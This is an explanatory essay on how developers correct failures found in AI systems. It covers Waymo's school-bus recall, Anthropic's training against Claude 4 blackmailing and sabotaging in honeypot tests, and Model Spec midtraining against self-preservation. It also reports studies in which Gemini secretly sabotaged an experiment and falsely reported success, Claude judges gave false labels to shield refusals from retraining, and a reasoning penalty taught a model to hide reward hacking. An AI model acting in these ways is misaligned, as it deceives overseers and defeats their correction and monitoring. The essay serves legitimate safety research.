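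A different safeguard came closer to that test. The team had a general vision-language model, which had no refusal training for these tasks, check each instruction and camera image before the robot acted. Its average catch rate across hazard categories was 77%. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, such as throwing valuables in the bin, and it wrongly stopped about 10% of safe tasks. The model had evidently learned a good deal about danger from ordinary pretraining. As with the chat models that already rejected most plain harmful requests, much of the problem was getting the system to act on that knowledge.

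### Waymo and the school buses

Simulated accidents are only useful if what the system learns from them also works on real roads. The best-documented recent case of a developer correcting a dangerous driving error is that of Waymo, whose driverless cars kept passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must generally stop while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm.

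According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. The old feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method was dangerous only in combination with it, so a test of either one alone could easily have missed the hazard.

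Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The update made the vehicles prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

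In a letter of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, and in one of these a student was still in the road. These five don't prove that the new software failed, because the update did not reach every car until 17 November. A district official, Pickford, later told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

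Violations continued after the update was complete. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The car had acted cautiously by stopping and asking for help, but the person gave the wrong answer. The 2025 defect involved a different mistake, so even a perfect fix for it might not have prevented this violation.

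In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

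The fact that most incidents came after the fix does not show that it failed, because this compares counts and not rates. If the count covered three school months before the fix and nine after it, the monthly rate could have fallen by 60% and most incidents would still have come afterwards. If the cars also drove more each month after the fix, the rate per mile would have fallen even further. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and what caused each violation.

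The official documents also don't establish that Waymo trained its cars on the failures. The recall report describes a software update that changed a priority, which engineers might have done by retraining a network, rewriting a rule, or both. The Texas Tribune reports that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise them, but the recall fix was complete by then. The case is therefore evidence about how hard it is to correct a known failure in the field, and only weak evidence about training on failures.

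In 2026, Waymo dealt with other hazards by keeping its cars away from them. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might have been too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept driving. That day the company added restrictions on driving when and where the risk of flooding was high, according to NHTSA's recall report (2026). Another recall covered software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. Such limits work before anyone has collected enough failures to train on, but a company can impose them only once it knows the hazard exists.

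## What developers report from training production models

It is unclear from Waymo's recall reports whether the company trained its cars on their failures. Anthropic has described in much more detail how it changed its language models' training after they failed. Kutasov and colleagues explain why they think Claude 4 models blackmailed people in honeypot scenarios, compare several kinds of training meant to stop it, and report what happened when they left out parts of that training.

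### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

The team considered three possible causes. Claude's safety training could have rewarded the wrong behaviour, training in other skills could have had a harmful side effect, or the safety training could have failed to cover situations like these. Kutasov and colleagues favour the last. At the time, nearly all the safety training consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the honeypots the model worked as an agent and could act without asking anyone.

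The developers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. This fits well with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on the character it played in chats. The evidence that the bad behaviour isn't a side effect of other training is weaker. Further reinforcement learning made the models behave better, but it used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't reveal damage from training in programming or other skills.

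### Drills with the right answers

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios like the ones in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Another model then checked the transcripts, and the team discarded those in which the assistant chose the unethical option. These scenarios, called honeypots, are failure examples only because they invite a harmful act. The model learns to imitate a correct response, much as a pilot practices one in a simulated engine failure. The results therefore don't support training a model to imitate blackmail.

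The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of fine-tuning, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios.

| Fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, assistant also reasons about its values (29 million) | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million) | About 1% |
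| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas (3 million) | About 1% |
| The advice, without the step that improves users' requests | 2% |
| The advice, without the step that improves the answers | 19% |

In the second row, misbehaviour fell by only a third, even though the training scenarios resembled the test closely enough that analogical transfer should have been easy. The problem seems to be the answers, which came from a model that was itself prone to misbehave. In one transcript that passed the check, an AI that assesses damaged ship propellers considers sabotaging a rival system. It argues at length that the rival is dangerous, then rejects sabotage in a single sentence. The AI acts correctly, but most of its reasoning could equally be used to argue for the sabotage.

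Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that a Google DeepMind team had a similar experience with Gemini. Removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often left the bad behaviour in place, including blackmail in the same honeypot scenario. For some small sets of requests, deleting the requests did not remove the blackmail, but having a different model answer them did. Answers that look harmless can evidently pass on habits of the model that wrote them, although Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the answers are responsible.

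To get better reasoning, Kutasov's team gave Claude an extra instruction when it wrote responses. In the most effective version, they asked it to admit uncertainty, act openly, object to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The team deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to reason this way without being asked. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, leaves the instruction in the training data.

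The team also trained on excellent responses preceded by a ruthless instruction to "stop at nothing", and reports that this reduced misbehaviour further. The mathematics of imitation training predicts such an effect, because a good response is less likely after a ruthless instruction. This is one of the few results in the study suggesting that a failure example adds something to a good answer.

Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, which supplied rewards in reinforcement learning, worked even less well than discarding those in which the AI misbehaved. The preference model's scores were a poor measure of conduct in these scenarios.

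Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the honeypots may not explain the gap. Still, Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect score on the hazard it was trained on did not predict its behavior on the others.

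### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Claude wrote the advice conversations in six steps:

1. It received Anthropic's constitution and a summary of the worrying behaviour, which was taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and listed relevant principles.
2. For each principle, it invented situations in which a user faces a difficult choice.
3. It drafted the user's message.
4. It reviewed the message and rewrote it to sound more like a real person.
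5. It answered the message under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. A fresh copy of Claude read the whole conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to change without human approval. Attackers have been exploiting the approval delay, but an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a figure because the grid's operators, executives and perhaps regulators should decide. It asks what caused the earlier outage and suggests allowing immediate action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

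Leaving out the fourth step made no clear difference. Leaving out the sixth raised misbehaviour to 19%, almost as high as with no training. In that version, the users still faced temptations to break rules, and the assistant had still been told to follow the constitution when it answered. Training on text about possible misconduct therefore achieved very little by itself, and nearly all of the benefit depended on how well the answers explained what to do.

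The failure still influenced the training, because Anthropic used its knowledge of what had gone wrong to choose which principles to teach in the first step. In the training conversations the assistant gave advice and took no action, unlike in the test, but the team had designed them with the tested behaviour in mind. A developer can't aim training like this at a hazard that nobody has discovered. The model's better results on a broader audit are more encouraging about undiscovered hazards, because the audit covered many kinds of misbehaviour.

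### Documents and stories about good conduct

Anthropic also trained models on synthetic documents before fine-tuning. Some were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts about the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved admirably. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. These models had much less safety training than Claude Sonnet 4, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table.

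About 12,000 of the stories portrayed good "mental health". Their characters set boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations, and the narration explained how they reached their decisions. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of the stories was about blackmail. Tice's team had much less success with rewritten novels. The narrated reasons might explain the difference, but Kutasov and colleagues are not sure that the psychological content matters. Any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

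Claude wrote the documents under instructions not to include examples of AI models violating the constitution, in case later models learned that this is how they behave. Kutasov's team did not compare the result with that from documents that included such failures. OpenAI's midtraining study made a similar comparison and found little difference in agents' behaviour.

In Anthropic's test, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The exercises used in that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so both stages trained the model in the same direction. That may be why the result differs from that of Baines and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning greatly weakened the effect of their documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

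The last experiment varied the reinforcement learning exercises, which were originally mostly harmful requests or jailbreaks in a plain chat. Anthropic's team left the requests unchanged but added longer, more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the task. Models still improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, where tools matter. The gain was small, but the pilots at Delft also benefited from more varied practice with the same faults.

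### Giving the reasons before the examples

Good examples often fit several different rules, as Gold found with correct sentences. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether a model learns the intended rule if it is first trained on the reasons for it. They wrote two explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One was that the preferred cheeses were affordable, and the other was that they were American. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first explanation and another on documents about the second, then trained both on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

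The team then applied the method to a model's desire to preserve itself. Their documents explained why fear of shutdown distorts judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify harmful means. The documents also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Next, the team trained the models to imitate ordinary chats that followed these principles. In honeypot tests where an email agent discovers that it may be replaced, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on chats with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

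The format changed a lot between the chats and the agent's work, but the subject changed less, because the documents dealt with fear of replacement and the honeypots provoked it. The documents' advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on up to 80,000 chats that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, although both versions were so close to zero that the test could hardly separate them.

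Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. One version of their guidance contained only five rules. A second added explanations of the values behind each rule, and a third added the same amount of text in more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B twisted rules this way 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

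These experiments used open models, not production versions of Claude. Together with Anthropic's ablation, though, they show that explanations change how far good behaviour generalises, even when the examples of behaviour stay the same. The simple calculations of learning theory could not show this.

### Known failures and new ones

Developers can often reduce a failure once they can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents knew which failure they had to fix, so this success does not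 extend to unseen hazards.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. Their tests included several Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards, all of which had received the training that Kutasov's team developed. Opus 4.5 had scored 0% on the original honeypots.

In one scenario, a model works as a research agent on an experiment it has objected to on ethical grounds. Five Claude models intervened without permission in 39 of 100 runs, for example by putting the experiment on hold, but they always told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and reported a successful run.

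Claude models were less open when they acted as judges. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help run a surveillance system, and asked whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was no. When the judges learned that this answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the wrong answer would instead discourage refusals, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%.

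Clearer definitions cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to answer. With the original definitions and an explicit option to decline, Claude judges still gave the wrong answer in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls. Some explained the values behind their false answers, writing that they were protecting good behaviour from being trained away.

Teaching a model to reason about ethics might make this kind of failure more likely, because it gives the model stronger reasons to resist an instruction. The experiment can't show this because it didn't include the same models without that training. Models from other companies gave the wrong answer in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about. The result is also a practical problem for failure training, because developers increasingly use models to decide which transcripts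 count as failures. If a model changes its labels to protect a behaviour, the training can reward behaviour it should penalise.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, so their rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The workplace scenarios also had only 20 runs per model, so a model that never misbehaved in those runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time. But a single well-documented case is enough to show that a model can pass the old honeypots and fail somewhere else.

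Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which also complicates these results. On this point, Lynch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues on training against scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that a model's developers don't share. Lynch and colleagues' own scenarios gave no clear sign that models behave better when they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. One of the organisation's central questions in Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) is whether training against misaligned preferences will fail. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, now puts less emphasis on evaluating current models, because such tests can't establish what the next generation will do.

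### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers read models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so a penalty on that text can hide a failure without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty meant for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

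During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs in the solutions suggest, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled while the rest fell from 89 to 80, so someone who counted only suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that training was working.

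In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about hacking. This result also fits the theoretical prediction that a penalty moves probability to the nearest alternative, which for this model was apparently to take shortcuts without discussing them.

Gemini's developers may have particular reason to worry about this. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because no test for it existed yet.

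### After OpenAI's security incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation led to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the incident showed isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation and restricted models' internet access. By November, it was monitoring most uses of its models and every internal use that involved tools.

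OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes three lines of work: securing research environments, monitoring more of the models' reasoning, and advancing alignment research. The first two can prevent or detect harm without changing the model's tendencies. Google's experience is relevant because monitoring reasoning works only as long as training doesn't teach the model to omit its misconduct from that reasoning.

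OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI. Its guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, combines containment during research with alignment tests and monitoring once employees or customers use a model.

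Monitoring could also provide better failure examples than developers can invent, because it records mistakes the model makes in real work. By the logic of DAgger, those are the situations where the model most needs training on the right response. But an incident used in training can't later test how the model handles an unseen hazard, so developers have to keep some incidents out of training. Anthropic similarly kept its original blackmail scenarios as tests and trained models on other material.

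### Evidence from inside a company

Only a developer can report on its largest models, its reinforcement learning exercises and what went wrong in internal use. Kutasov and colleagues could test ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with tens of millions of tokens and then apply them to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. Most outside researchers work with much smaller models, and several of the effects they find vary by model.

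However, progress between production models is poor evidence for any one method. Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic changed its safety documents, fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning exercises and rewards, so Opus 4.5's perfect score on the honeypots can't be credited to the advice conversations or any other single change. The experiments that changed one step and kept the rest the same are much stronger evidence, even though they used an older model. Kutasov and colleagues add that other companies might get different results, since the methods depend on Anthropic's models, tests and constitution.

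The company also wrote most of the tests. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes its mix of fixed tests, monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has shortcomings. Outsiders can check such work only if they have suitable models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI about models that come to care about pleasing their grader. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This shows that a result from one company's training may not hold elsewhere, but it doesn't refute the original finding, which concerned other models.

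In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets rules for secure access, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors could write test hazards and keep them secret from the training team until training ends.
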